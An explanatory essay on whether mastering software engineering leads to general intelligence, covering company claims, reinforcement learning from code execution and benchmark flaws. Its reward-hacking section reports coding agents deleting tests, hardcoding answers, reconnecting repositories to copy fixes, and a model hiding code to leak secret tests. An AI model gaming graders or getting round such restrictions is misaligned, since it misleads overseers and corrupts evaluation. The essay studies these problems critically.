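# Coding as a route to general intelligence

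## What the claim says and who makes it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the ability of a machine to match or surpass people across most kinds of cognitive work. Several companies trying to build it, including Poolside, Reflection AI and Magic, started with AI that writes software. Their founders argue that a machine that masters programming will lead to machines that can do the other kinds of work. People at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build general-purpose models, have made related arguments. They all agree more on the importance of code than on the reasons for it.

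### Models, training and agents

All of these companies work with language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection that includes code. Predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry, so a pretrained model ends up with a great deal of knowledge about the world. It learns programming in the same way.

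Post-training covers whatever the makers do after pretraining. They may fine-tune the model on worked examples. They may also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the network towards the attempts that scored higher. In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says that pretraining produces an AI that has learned many things about the world, and that RL makes it practise applying them.

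People can score the attempts, but this is slow and costs money. For some tasks a program can compute the score instead, for instance by running code against a set of tests and counting how many it passes. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward.

A coding agent is a model working in a loop. The model writes code, a computer runs it, the output goes back to the model as text, and the model writes again until it stops. The software that supplies the tools and prompts and controls the loop is called the harness. If the harness can open files and run commands, a model that produces only text can change things on a real machine.

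### The three coding companies

Warner and Kant, who founded Poolside in April 2023, make the boldest version of the claim. In *Poolside's journey to AGI*, they call the mastery of software development "the fastest path to AGI". They think nobody can complete a long software project, with its many steps and choices, without a model of the world and the ability to reason, plan and weigh alternatives. They call these abilities "base intelligence" and argue that a machine that acquired them by building software could use them for other purposes too. Poolside plans first to assist developers, then to let anyone build software with the AI leading and the person helping, and finally to generalise these capabilities "to all other fields". The essay covers the last step in a single line and doesn't describe a method for it.

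A longer essay with the same title, also signed by both founders, has a different emphasis. In *poolside's journey to AGI*, Wang, Zinov and colleagues call software engineering "a proxy for general intelligence" and favour it because a model can practise on it. Software takes broad knowledge and intricate reasoning, yet every experiment runs on a computer and returns an objective result. They contrast this with the web, which holds a finite stock of difficult material and mostly shows finished products without the thinking behind them. But training on a proxy works only as long as progress on the proxy and progress on the real target go together, and the essay doesn't measure whether they do.

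The company's founders also made a more modest claim in *Announcing our $500 million fundraise to make progress towards AGI* (Warner and Kant, 2024). They predicted that software development would be the first economically important capability in which AI reaches and passes the human level. They reasoned that the world would already have AGI if data and computing power were unlimited, but because both are scarce, AI should get there first in the field where it can generate its own feedback. This prediction may well be right even if progress in software does not help AI reach the human level in other fields.

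Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of Reflection AI, helped to create AlphaGo, the program that beat the human world champion at Go in 2016. The Reflection AI team describes AlphaGo and its relatives as "narrow" superintelligent systems, but says in *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025) that solving autonomous coding "will enable superintelligence more broadly". The team plans to build a superintelligent coding system first, and then use "this blueprint" to expand to all other kinds of work on a computer.

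That plan contains two different ideas. One is that the abilities themselves "seamlessly transfer", so that a system trained on code gets better at, say, accounting without practising it. The word "blueprint" suggests another, that the company would repeat its method in accounting, with accounting tasks and some way of scoring them. If only the method transfers, code is a first test of it, and the company must again find a way to score tasks in each new field.

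Magic's chief executive, Eric Steinberger, makes an argument that depends less on coding skill transferring to other domains. In Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, he calls an AI software engineer "the MVP of AGI" (its minimum viable product), "because then it creates everything else". He reasons that a great software engineer could do everyone's job at Magic, which builds AI models. An AI with that ability could improve the models, and the methods for keeping them safe, without waiting for scarce human researchers. Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, summarizes the goal as automating "AI research and code generation". Steinberger saw no point in training a video generator first, since a model that can code could presumably produce one later.

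These statements are forecasts rather than findings. They come from a fundraising announcement, company essays written partly to recruit staff, and a conversation between a founder and his investor. Warner and Kant add that they hold their strong opinions "weakly" in the face of data, which is appropriate for a forecast that has yet to be tested.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Google co-founder Sergey Brin told the staff behind the Gemini models in a February 2025 memo that "code matters most" because AGI "will happen with takeoff", his word for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. He expected this to take a lot of human help at first, and he wanted the models to work on Google's own code. The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* includes the full memo, and 9to5Google reported the same reasoning from it. In a later memo, quoted in The Decoder's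 *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, Brin urged staff to "turn our models into primary developers" of code. He had no formal role at Google beyond his board seat when the first memo leaked, so the memos are better evidence of his own beliefs than of company doctrine.

He has since said, in the public interview *Sergey Brin* (2026), that training a model for coding can help its mathematical reasoning, and vice versa, but he gave no figures. Mathematics is also one of the fields closest to programming, equally exact and often equally easy to check, so even a large effect there would be little evidence that coding helps with law or teaching.

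Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company already delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It says that this trend, taken far enough and with enough computing power, points to recursive self-improvement, in which a system could design and develop its own successor unaided. It adds that Anthropic has not reached this point and that it "is not inevitable". Coding agents are one stage in the paper's history of Anthropic's own work. People wrote the code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files.

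OpenAI's case rests more on code as a tool. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presents a new model for Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI says the agent now writes code to operate a computer and complete whole jobs, rather than as the end product. It calls the result a foundation for "a more general collaborator on the computer". The company also makes a limited appeal to self-improvement, since the Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment.

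Brockman told Kantrowitz in an interview that the Codex app combines an agent that can write software with a general harness that can use tools. Someone can connect the harness to spreadsheets or documents, and the agent then helps with office work. Some of the generality of a coding agent therefore comes from ordinary engineering around the model, and a user who watches Codex tidy a spreadsheet cannot tell how much the model's training on code contributed. Brockman is betting that text models will reach AGI, and he lists coding as only one facet of text, alongside science and personal wellness.

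AI labs also have a commercial reason to work on coding. According to Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google believe that coding agents may improve the models' own code and so lead to AGI. The article also notes that coding tools bring in revenue while the labs spend far more than they earn. It quotes nobody from the labs on either motive. A lab could have both, and the commercial motive would keep it working on code even if the argument about AGI failed. A lab's investment in coding is therefore poor evidence that the argument is sound.

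### What counts as general intelligence

How much coding has to accomplish depends on the goal, which people define differently. "Superintelligence" normally means ability far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Reflection AI's team uses it to mean an autonomous system that will do "most cognitive work on a computer" and find better ways of working, as AlphaGo found new strategies in Go. That definition excludes physical work, such as surgery and plumbing, and thinking that people do away from a screen, such as managing a classroom of eight-year-olds. Reflection could therefore reach superintelligence by its own definition while people still did much of the world's work.

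Kant made a similar distinction in a 2025 conference talk. Air Street Press reports that he predicted the leading models would reach the human level in most knowledge work "done behind a screen" within 36 months. According to the same report, Poolside does not try to imitate a human with eyes, ears and limbs, because Kant regards long and complex reasoning in digital environments as the real foundation of AGI. Wang and colleagues, also at Poolside, accept that intelligence includes vision, spatial understanding and physical interaction, but they expect these to become "dramatically easier" for a system that can already reason about the world in language.

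Brin defines AGI differently, as AI that can improve itself, according to the summary published with his 2026 interview. He acknowledges that other people's definitions include dealing with the physical world. The case for coding is easy to make under his definition, because AI systems consist largely of software and improving them depends in good part on being able to write it. But the definition doesn't cover what comes after self-improvement, which matters to someone who takes AGI to mean a machine that could do most office jobs.

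### The premises, and three strengths of conclusion

Taken together, the statements contain four premises:

- Code is checkable. A computer can score a program by running it, so a model can practise on an enormous number of tasks without a person grading each attempt.
- Code improves AI. A model that writes software well can help to build better models.
- Code builds tools. Programs do other work, from calculating taxes to operating a browser, so a model that can write the right program for a job can get the job done.
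- The skill carries over. A model that improves at programming also improves at tasks of a kind that was absent from its training, which is what researchers mean by transfer.

Checkability alone is enough only to produce a very good programmer. Getting from there to general intelligence requires one of the remaining premises, and the companies rely on different ones. Poolside needs the skill to carry over to other domains. Steinberger, Brin and Anthropic's staff rely on the programmer improving AI, and OpenAI's announcement relies on tools. Evidence against one company's case may therefore leave another's intact. If an experiment showed that training on code does nothing for legal reasoning, that would be a serious problem for Poolside's founders but not for Steinberger, because his coder only has to build the system that will do the legal reasoning.

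He could not dismiss every such result. AI research includes deciding which experiment deserves a month of computing time and what an ambiguous result means, and neither is programming in the ordinary sense. A coder that takes over the research has to get those abilities from somewhere. The appeal to tools has a similar gap, since somebody must know which program the job needs. All of the routes therefore implicitly depend on some transfer from coding to other skills, though how far it must extend varies a lot.

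The same premises can support conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that training on code makes a model better at other things. Brin's remark about mathematics is a claim of this kind. It could be true even if the gain were small and some other training gave a larger one.

A much stronger conclusion is that mastery of software would be enough by itself to bring AGI. Steinberger's "creates everything else" amounts to this. Anyone defending it has to explain how a system that has mastered software would also master each of the other large areas of cognitive work, including those where no program can check whether an answer is good.

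Poolside concludes that coding is the shortest route to general intelligence. This is a comparison, so facts about coding alone cannot settle it. One would also have to know how long the alternatives take, such as training on every kind of task at once, or starting from mathematics, or from video and robots. Coding might help a great deal, or even be sufficient, and still take longer than another route. The shortest route could also begin with code and require other things afterwards, as Poolside's three steps seem to allow.

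"Shortest" also needs a unit, such as years or computing power. Warner and Kant explain the order of their steps partly by Poolside's need to survive for the long term, and customers already pay for coding tools. A small company may only be able to take a route that brings in revenue, even if another would take fewer years or less computing power. That is a sound reason to begin with code, but it doesn't apply to a rival with more money.

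### What "mastering software engineering" includes

We have assumed so far that software engineering is one well-defined skill. Suppose a hospital wants a program to schedule its nurses and operating theatres each week.

The engineer may receive a complete specification that lists the staff, their qualifications and the rules for the rota. Nobody may start a shift within eleven hours of finishing the last one, and every ward must have two senior nurses at all times. The program must choose the cheapest rota that satisfies these rules. Writing this program is difficult because the number of possible rotas is enormous, but checking whether a rota obeys the rules is easy because another program can go through it line by line. A model could practise on thousands of such problems and get a reliable score for nearly every attempt.

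Without a specification, the engineer has to visit the hospital and discover that one surgeon's operations always overrun, that the payroll office and the ward define "senior" differently, and that the nurses informally swap shifts to fit school hours and would resent any software that stopped them. The rule about rest has an exception for emergencies, and somebody must decide what counts as one. These discoveries determine whether the finished program is useful. Making them requires some knowledge of medicine and employment law, and the ability to notice what people leave out when they describe their work.

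Software engineers work for customers in many fields, such as shipping insurance and tax administration. An engineer who could do the whole job for every such field would need a working grasp of all of them. A machine with that ability would already have general intelligence, at least for everything except physical work. If mastering software engineering means this, then mastery does bring AGI, but the claim is useless as a plan because its first step already requires building AGI.

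If mastery means writing programs to a given specification, the first stage is much more tractable. The resulting system would be excellent at building what others specify, but it would still have to acquire the specification writer's knowledge of hospitals in some other way. The companies' answer must be that skill at satisfying specifications grows into skill at working out what they should be, and their argument then depends almost entirely on that transfer.

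Poolside's founders appear to use both meanings. They use the wide one, the engineer who visits the hospital, when they say that long software projects require a model of the world. They use the narrow one, the engineer who receives the specification, when they say that a model can learn from the results of running its code. The wide meaning makes it plausible that coding skill would lead to AGI, and the narrow one makes it plausible that training can produce that skill. Combining the two does not show that a single skill has both properties.

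Steinberger describes a fairly broad role for his product. He wants to tell the machine roughly what he is after and have it help him clarify the rest, as his best engineer does. He also wants it to be very reliable. When asked about agents that were solving about 14 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, he said he wanted 99 percent or more, so that nobody would have to review the code. These demands are separate, because the rota program could meet its specification every week even if the specification was wrong about the hospital.

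The companies can reply that the two meanings are the ends of a scale. Real software projects fall all along it, and many contain part of a field's knowledge. A model that repairs a fault in a hospital system has to deal with wards, shifts and on-call duty, and the tests that score the repair contain some of the hospital's rules. Pretraining has also already exposed the model to nursing handbooks and employment statutes, so practice on code might only have to teach it to use that knowledge over a long project. This fits the view of Wang and colleagues, who hold that human language is the key to generalisation and that RL's role is to get more out of it.

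The reply partly answers the dilemma, but it also weakens the slogan. On this account, most of the knowledge comes from text, and coding adds practice in reasoning and planning. Coding would then help, perhaps a great deal, but it would not be enough on its own. Whether it is the shortest way would depend on whether other kinds of practice teach reasoning and planning better. How much a model learns about a field from the practice itself depends on how much of the field the tests capture. Tests for a nursing rota, for example, capture rest periods and staffing levels far better than the reasons nurses stay in their jobs.

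## How running code trains a model

A model can practise writing programs to a specification because a computer can run each program and score the result. Poolside calls its version reinforcement learning from code execution feedback, or RLCEF. In 2024 Warner and Kant wrote that Poolside's models were attempting millions of tasks across 130,000 real codebases, with feedback from running every solution. They compared this to a human developer, who writes some code, runs it, and tries something else if it fails.

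### One training step

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which also records each change as a commit. If somebody fixed a bug in 2021 and added tests to confirm the fix, the repository still contains the code from before and after the fix, along with the tests.

The Poolside Team's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two of the company's coding models, explains how Poolside turns such commits into training tasks. A program restores the code to its state before the commit and takes the tests and the description of the change from the commit. The programmer's change serves as a reference solution. Poolside then checks that the tests fail without the reference solution and pass with it, which removes commits whose tests are unrelated to the change. After Poolside also filtered for the repository's popularity and code quality, between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks remained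 from about 236,000 commits.

Suppose the task is to change a hospital's scheduling program so that it no longer gives a nurse two shifts within eleven hours. A training step then goes as follows.

1. The system copies the old repository into a sandbox, a sealed environment where programs run as if on a separate computer. The model receives the request but not the tests.
2. The model works on the files as a coding agent until it stops.
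3. The system runs the hidden tests on the files as the model left them. In Poolside's setup the score is simply pass or fail.
4. The model makes several attempts at the same task, each from an identical copy of the repository. It chooses each piece of text partly at random, so the attempts differ.
5. The training procedure compares the scores and adjusts the network so that it becomes more likely to produce the text of the better attempts.

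Training uses the results of running code in two ways. During an attempt, the model receives them as text, such as an error message, and at the end they determine its score. *RLEF* (2024) compared training with and without these messages, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with three tries at each programming problem. The model solved 10.2 percent of the test problems before training, 16.0 percent after RL with error messages between tries, and 10.9 percent after RL with the same reward but no messages. On a separate set of validation problems, the solve rate rose from 8.9 percent to 17.2 percent with messages and 12.2 percent without. The model is small and old by now, so the percentages don't carry over to current systems, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from learning to respond to feedback between tries.

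### From scores to adjustments

Training requires comparing each attempt's score with the score the model usually gets on that task. One way to estimate the usual score is to train a second network to predict it. Chowdhery (2025), of Reflection AI, explains in her talk *RL for Autonomous Coding* that Group Relative Policy Optimization needs no second network because it compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task.

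Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, use a close relative of this method. For each attempt they compute an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread around their mean.

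Say the model makes eight attempts and two of them pass. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, which is about +1.73. Each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. When fewer attempts pass, each passing attempt gets a larger advantage and changes the network more. If only one had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, and if seven had passed, each would have received +0.38.

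A positive advantage makes the model more likely to produce that attempt's text, and a negative advantage makes it less likely. The procedure leaves out text that came from the tools, because the model didn't write it. It also limits how much a single update can gain from changing an attempt's probability. Mehta and colleagues took sixteen tasks at a time, with eight attempts at each, and used the 128 attempts for two updates of the model.

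This is a coarse way to assign credit. One number covers everything the model wrote during an attempt, which may run to more than a hundred steps. If the agent spent forty steps editing the wrong file before it found the fault, a pass reinforces those forty steps as well. Wasted steps should occur more often in failures than in successes, but the difference only shows over many attempts. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from Alibaba, describes two penalties that make the signal a little finer. One applies to the specific pieces of text in which the model called a tool in the wrong format, and the other to attempts that run past a maximum number of turns.

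### Hard tasks and partial credit

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the network learns nothing from the task. The attempts still use as much computing power as any others.

We can calculate how often this occurs. If each attempt passes with probability $q$, independently of the others, all eight agree with probability

$$q^8 + (1-q)^8$$

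For a task that the model solves half the time, the chance of getting no signal is under 1 percent. It is 43 percent at $q = 0.1$ and 66 percent at $q = 0.05$, as Mehta and colleagues point out. At $q = 0.01$ it reaches 92 percent. Pass/fail scoring therefore gives the least signal on the tasks that the model most needs to learn. The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the model solves nine times in ten also gives no signal 43 percent of the time. A developer whose model is improving therefore has to keep finding harder tasks. The Qwen Team estimates how often the model passes each task and discards the ones that are too easy, along with failures that look like noise. This saves computing power, but it doesn't help the model with tasks it almost never solves.

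Mehta and colleagues' remedy is to give credit for part of the job. Their repository tasks have two sets of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests check the behaviour that the request asks for, and they fail on the original code. "Pass-to-pass" tests check what the program could already do, and they pass on the original code. The reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{all pass-to-pass tests pass}] \times \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{j=1}^{N_F} F_j$$

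where $F_j$ is the result of the $j$-th check of the requested behaviour and $N_F$ is the number of such checks. The first factor is 1 if the attempt leaves all the existing behaviour intact, and 0 otherwise. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 new checks without breaking anything scores 0.25. An attempt that meets all 12 but breaks one of a hundred old tests scores 0.

In an example group of eight attempts, none succeeds completely. Two meet 9 of the 12 checks, three meet 6, and two meet 3. The eighth meets all 12 but breaks an old feature. Under pass/fail scoring, all eight would get zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. Under the new reward, the attempts that meet 9 checks have an advantage of about +1.29, those that meet 6 have +0.26, those that meet 3 have −0.77, and the one that breaks the old feature has −1.81.

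Without the gate, that last attempt would have scored highest. A model could then learn to break old features whenever this made the new ones easier to build. The gate prevents this because an attempt that breaks even one old test gets no reward, however much new behaviour it adds. But it also makes the whole reward depend on the old tests being sound, so a perfect attempt gets nothing if one of them fails at random.

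Partial credit also counts tests rather than requirements. In one of Mehta and colleagues' examples, the model got only one of the task's 20 requirements wrong, by defining two functions in the wrong place, but this caused 16 of the 137 tests to fail. If fewer tests had covered that requirement, the same mistake would have lowered the score less.

Training a strong open model with this reward on 1,700 tasks raised its scores on all six outside coding benchmarks the researchers tried, though this doesn't show how much of the gain came from partial credit. The researchers work at Surge AI, which built the tasks, so they have an interest in showing that such tasks are useful. Experts wrote each task so that every stated requirement had its own checks. Writing tasks this way is much slower than taking them from old commits, but the tests in those commits often check only what the original programmer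 was worried about.

### Why code suits this method

Comparing attempts within a group makes sense only if they all start from the same situation. This is easy with software, because the system can copy the sandbox as often as needed and delete the copies afterwards. A trainee teacher, by contrast, can't repeat a lesson eight times without the children remembering the earlier ones, and a hospital can't try eight different rotas in the same week to compare them.

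The supply of coding tasks is also enormous. Public repositories contain decades of bugs and fixes, and researchers can create more. The Qwen Team inserted bugs into working programs, using either a model or fixed rules. It kept a bug only if the existing tests then failed and passed again once the change was undone. The team then generated a matching description of the problem to complete each task. This produced about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages. A working program with good tests can therefore provide many tasks without anyone writing new tests.

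Running code gives objective feedback, in the sense that nobody has to judge each attempt. Warner and Kant list compilation, unit tests (short programs that each check one piece of behaviour) and measurements of speed as sources of this feedback. The usual alternative is a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Chowdhery warns that a model in training can find answers that score well under a reward model without doing the job. This is harder to do with a test that requires a specific output, such as the number 9.

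Finally, code can be tested without waiting for a physical process. An agronomist testing a treatment has to wait for the crop to grow, but a test suite often finishes in minutes, and thousands of sandboxes can run at once. Warner and Kant say that Poolside already manages millions of coding environments, each with its own build and test cycle. Mathematics and board games share most of these advantages. Games have another, because a program can compute exactly how each move changes the board, whereas Chowdhery notes that an agent in the real world can never fully predict how the systems around it will respond.

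### What a passing test leaves out

Chowdhery's talk gives a small example of a misleading test. Suppose the task is to write a function that squares a number, and the only test is that 2 should give 4. A function that doubles its input passes. Adding a test that 3 should give 9 exposes the mistake, but no finite list of tests rules out every wrong program. The important measure for training is how often real tests accept work that a competent engineer would reject.

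In a March study, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written patches as they normally would. The patches were for three of the twelve open-source Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks. Nearly all of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

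The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR treated that figure as the best achievable result and scaled the models' scores accordingly. Even after this adjustment, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch was on average about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke existing code or failed to fix the reported problem.

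METR notes that a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a review, which the models could not do, and that better prompting might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models because real projects often require tests.

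Even so, if the reward comes from tests of this quality, a patch that a maintainer would merge and one they would send back both score 1. Training reinforces both equally, so the model won't learn the difference from more practice.

Tests also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify, in one case a function named `get_annotation`. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features the description did not mention. One problem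 described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three.

These percentages apply to problems that a strong model kept failing, where flawed tests are bound to be common. If every other problem in the benchmark were sound, the overall rate would be about 16 percent. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated 5 to 10 percent. METR looked at a small sample of patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, since METR did not select the problems that are hardest for models.

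OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI investigators under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were again too strict, while others covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers found the second problem in 9.4 percent of the whole benchmark.

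OpenAI audited these tasks as measures of model ability, but developers build many training tasks from public commits in much the same way. If all eight attempts at a task are correct but only two use the function name that the tests expect, those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so training discourages six correct solutions. Poolside's check of its tasks would not catch this, because the reference solution uses the expected name and passes, while the untouched code fails.

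A model may also pass because it remembers the answer. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the problem statements. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's release notes. If such a problem were used in RL, a model that passed would be rewarded partly for having read the release notes.

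### Reward hacking

The problems described so far can occur even when a model attempts the task as intended. RL also reinforces anything else that raises the score, including reward hacking, which means exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known methods in repository tasks. An agent can change or delete the tests, write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or end the program early with a success signal.

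An agent can also look up the solution. Many tasks come from public projects that have since fixed the bug, so the fix is available online and sometimes remains in the repository's history. A copied fix may be good code that should pass the tests. The problem, as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains, is how the agent obtained it. A model rewarded for this gets better at finding other people's fixes, which doesn't help it with bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

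The Qwen Team had removed the obvious leaks, including the repository's links to its online copy. But in later stages of RL, the agents began to reconnect the repository to GitHub, the website that hosts it, or to download the project's history with other tools. The team couldn't cut off the network, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, it blocked any command that combined a link to a repository with a word for network access, and told the agent that the action was forbidden. The team then checked by hand and found that the cheating had effectively stopped. However, the rule targets methods the team had already seen. *The Verification Horizon* argues that such measures are not enough, because improving models may discover shortcuts that nobody anticipated, and proposes monitoring what agents do during their attempts.

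By June 2026 the problem was large enough to spoil a major measurement, METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

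METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, even though all three come from the same model, tasks and attempts. METR considers none of them robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR says the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends partly on the test. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

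This was an evaluation, so the scores were not used to update the model. If this had been training, counting those attempts as successes would have made the model more likely to cheat again.

### Better graders

The simplest way to make the reward harder to exploit is to hide the tests. An agent that can't see them can't tailor its code to them, so it has to work out for itself what might go wrong. Mehta and colleagues hide every test of the requested behaviour and give the agent no reference solution. Hiding tests fails if the agent finds them, and METR's examples show a capable model getting at hidden material. Hiding a test also doesn't correct it if it is wrong.

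The gate on existing behaviour addresses one of the maintainers' complaints, that patches broke other code. In about half of Mehta and colleagues' repository tasks, the task's author wrote additional hidden tests for this purpose. These tests protect only the behaviour the author thought to check. If the old scheduling program happened to list nurses alphabetically and the ward had come to rely on that, a patch could change the order and probably no test would fail.

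A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or a model scores one by one. It can cover qualities that matter to users but are difficult to express as a test. For web pages, the Qwen Team uses a model that can read images. The model goes through a checklist on layout and completeness, then checks screenshots from before and after a program clicks the buttons. The team uses the results to select examples for fine-tuning. But the judge is again a neural network, with the weakness that Chowdhery described. It can accept a page that looks right but isn't, so rubrics lose some of the objectivity that made code attractive.

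Behaviour that nobody scores may also get worse. The Poolside Team reports that without training on following instructions, RL tended to make its models forget rules such as which tools they were allowed to use. In over half of the tasks, the model broke such a rule and so received no reward, before its code was even evaluated. The team fixed this by adding examples with explicit rules to the fine-tuning data, which it could do because the rules were easy to write down.

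### What stays hard to check

Much of a software engineer's work comes before there is anything to test, but every task described here starts after someone has decided what the program should do. In Mehta and colleagues' tasks, experts specified the edge cases, the interfaces and what had to stay the same. In Poolside's, the original programmers had decided what the program should do by the time they made the commit. A model trained on either gets no practice in discovering unstated requirements, such as an emergency exception to the rule about nurses' rest. A developer could leave the exception out of the request and reward the model for asking about it, but someone would still have to know the exception to write the test.

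Design is hard to score because many designs pass the same tests. Two versions of the scheduling program might produce identical rotas today, but adding a second hospital might take a small change to one and a rewrite of the other. Speed and memory use can be measured now, but whether the program has the right structure depends on what its owners will want from it later, which no test written at the start can cover.

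Maintainability, the ease with which other people can understand and change the code, has the same delay. Programs can check formatting and flag unusually complicated code, but METR's maintainers judged something broader, and their decisions were noisy. They rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Yet they rated around 85 percent of all the human patches, including those they approved, as at least 80 percent of the way to being acceptable. METR takes this as a sign that the final decision is partly subjective. A reward built on such reviews would be slow, expensive and inconsistent.

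Warner and Kant expect part of the answer to come from agents working in live systems, whose work would produce records of how programs run and how well they serve their users. These records would reflect consequences that a sandbox misses, but they would lack the properties that made the sandbox useful. Feedback on a design decision might take a year to arrive, many other things would have changed in the meantime, and a company could not restore its payroll system to its earlier state to let the model try other designs. Chowdhery accepts that experience from real systems will always be incomplete, and that producing a patch is only part of an engineer's job.

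## What code in pretraining does for other abilities

A model reads many programs in pretraining before it attempts its first programming task in RL. Developers include code even when they do not intend the model for programming. Its share of the pretraining data has grown, from 4.5 percent for Meta's Llama 2 to 17 percent for Llama 3, according to *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025). Part of the reason is a widespread belief that reading code makes a model better at reasoning in general.

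### A conjecture about GPT-3.5

Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) made an early case for this belief in a blog post published shortly after ChatGPT's release. They asked how OpenAI had got from GPT-3, its 2020 model, to the much more capable GPT-3.5 series behind ChatGPT. One of the new abilities was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out the intermediate steps of a problem before answering. They thought this ability was "likely to be a magical side product of training on code".

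Their evidence was a pattern across released models. The original GPT-3, which they say had no training on code, could not reason in this way. A later version that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions did it poorly. The next model, code-davinci-002, was trained on a lot of code and did it well, as did the models OpenAI built on it. Google's PaLM, with about 5 percent code in its training data, could do it too. The idea was also plausible because a program sets out a task step by step, and predicting a line of code often requires using a definition from much earlier in the file.

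But code-davinci-002 differed from GPT-3 in other ways. Fu and colleagues thought it probably had a different base model, trained on newer data and able to take longer inputs, and might also have been larger. Any of these differences could have improved its reasoning, and outsiders couldn't vary one while holding the others fixed. They acknowledged in their post that there was "no hard evidence" that code was the cause. Interconnects' *Code*, a newsletter article that quotes the list of evidence, calls it circumstantial.

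Comparing open models doesn't entirely isolate the effect of code. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that if Code Llama reasons better than Llama 2, the cause could be the code or simply the additional training. Researchers have to train models from scratch to separate the two.

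### PanGu with and without code

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, trained a model called CodePanGu on about 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with PanGu, an existing family of Chinese models that had trained only on text. CodePanGu and the smaller PanGu each have 2.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The larger PanGu has 13 billion. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

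| Test | PanGu 2.6B | PanGu 13B | CodePanGu 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Chinese judicial examination | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science questions | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |

CodePanGu beat the text model of its own size on all four tests and the larger one on three. Ma and colleagues concluded that code improves general reasoning "almost without negative transfer on other tasks". But some of the gains are very small. The logic scores match 8, 10 and 9 correct answers out of 22, so CodePanGu's advantage there may be a single question. The tests also seem rather insensitive, since the larger text model, with five times as many parameters, did no better than the smaller one in law and slightly worse in science.

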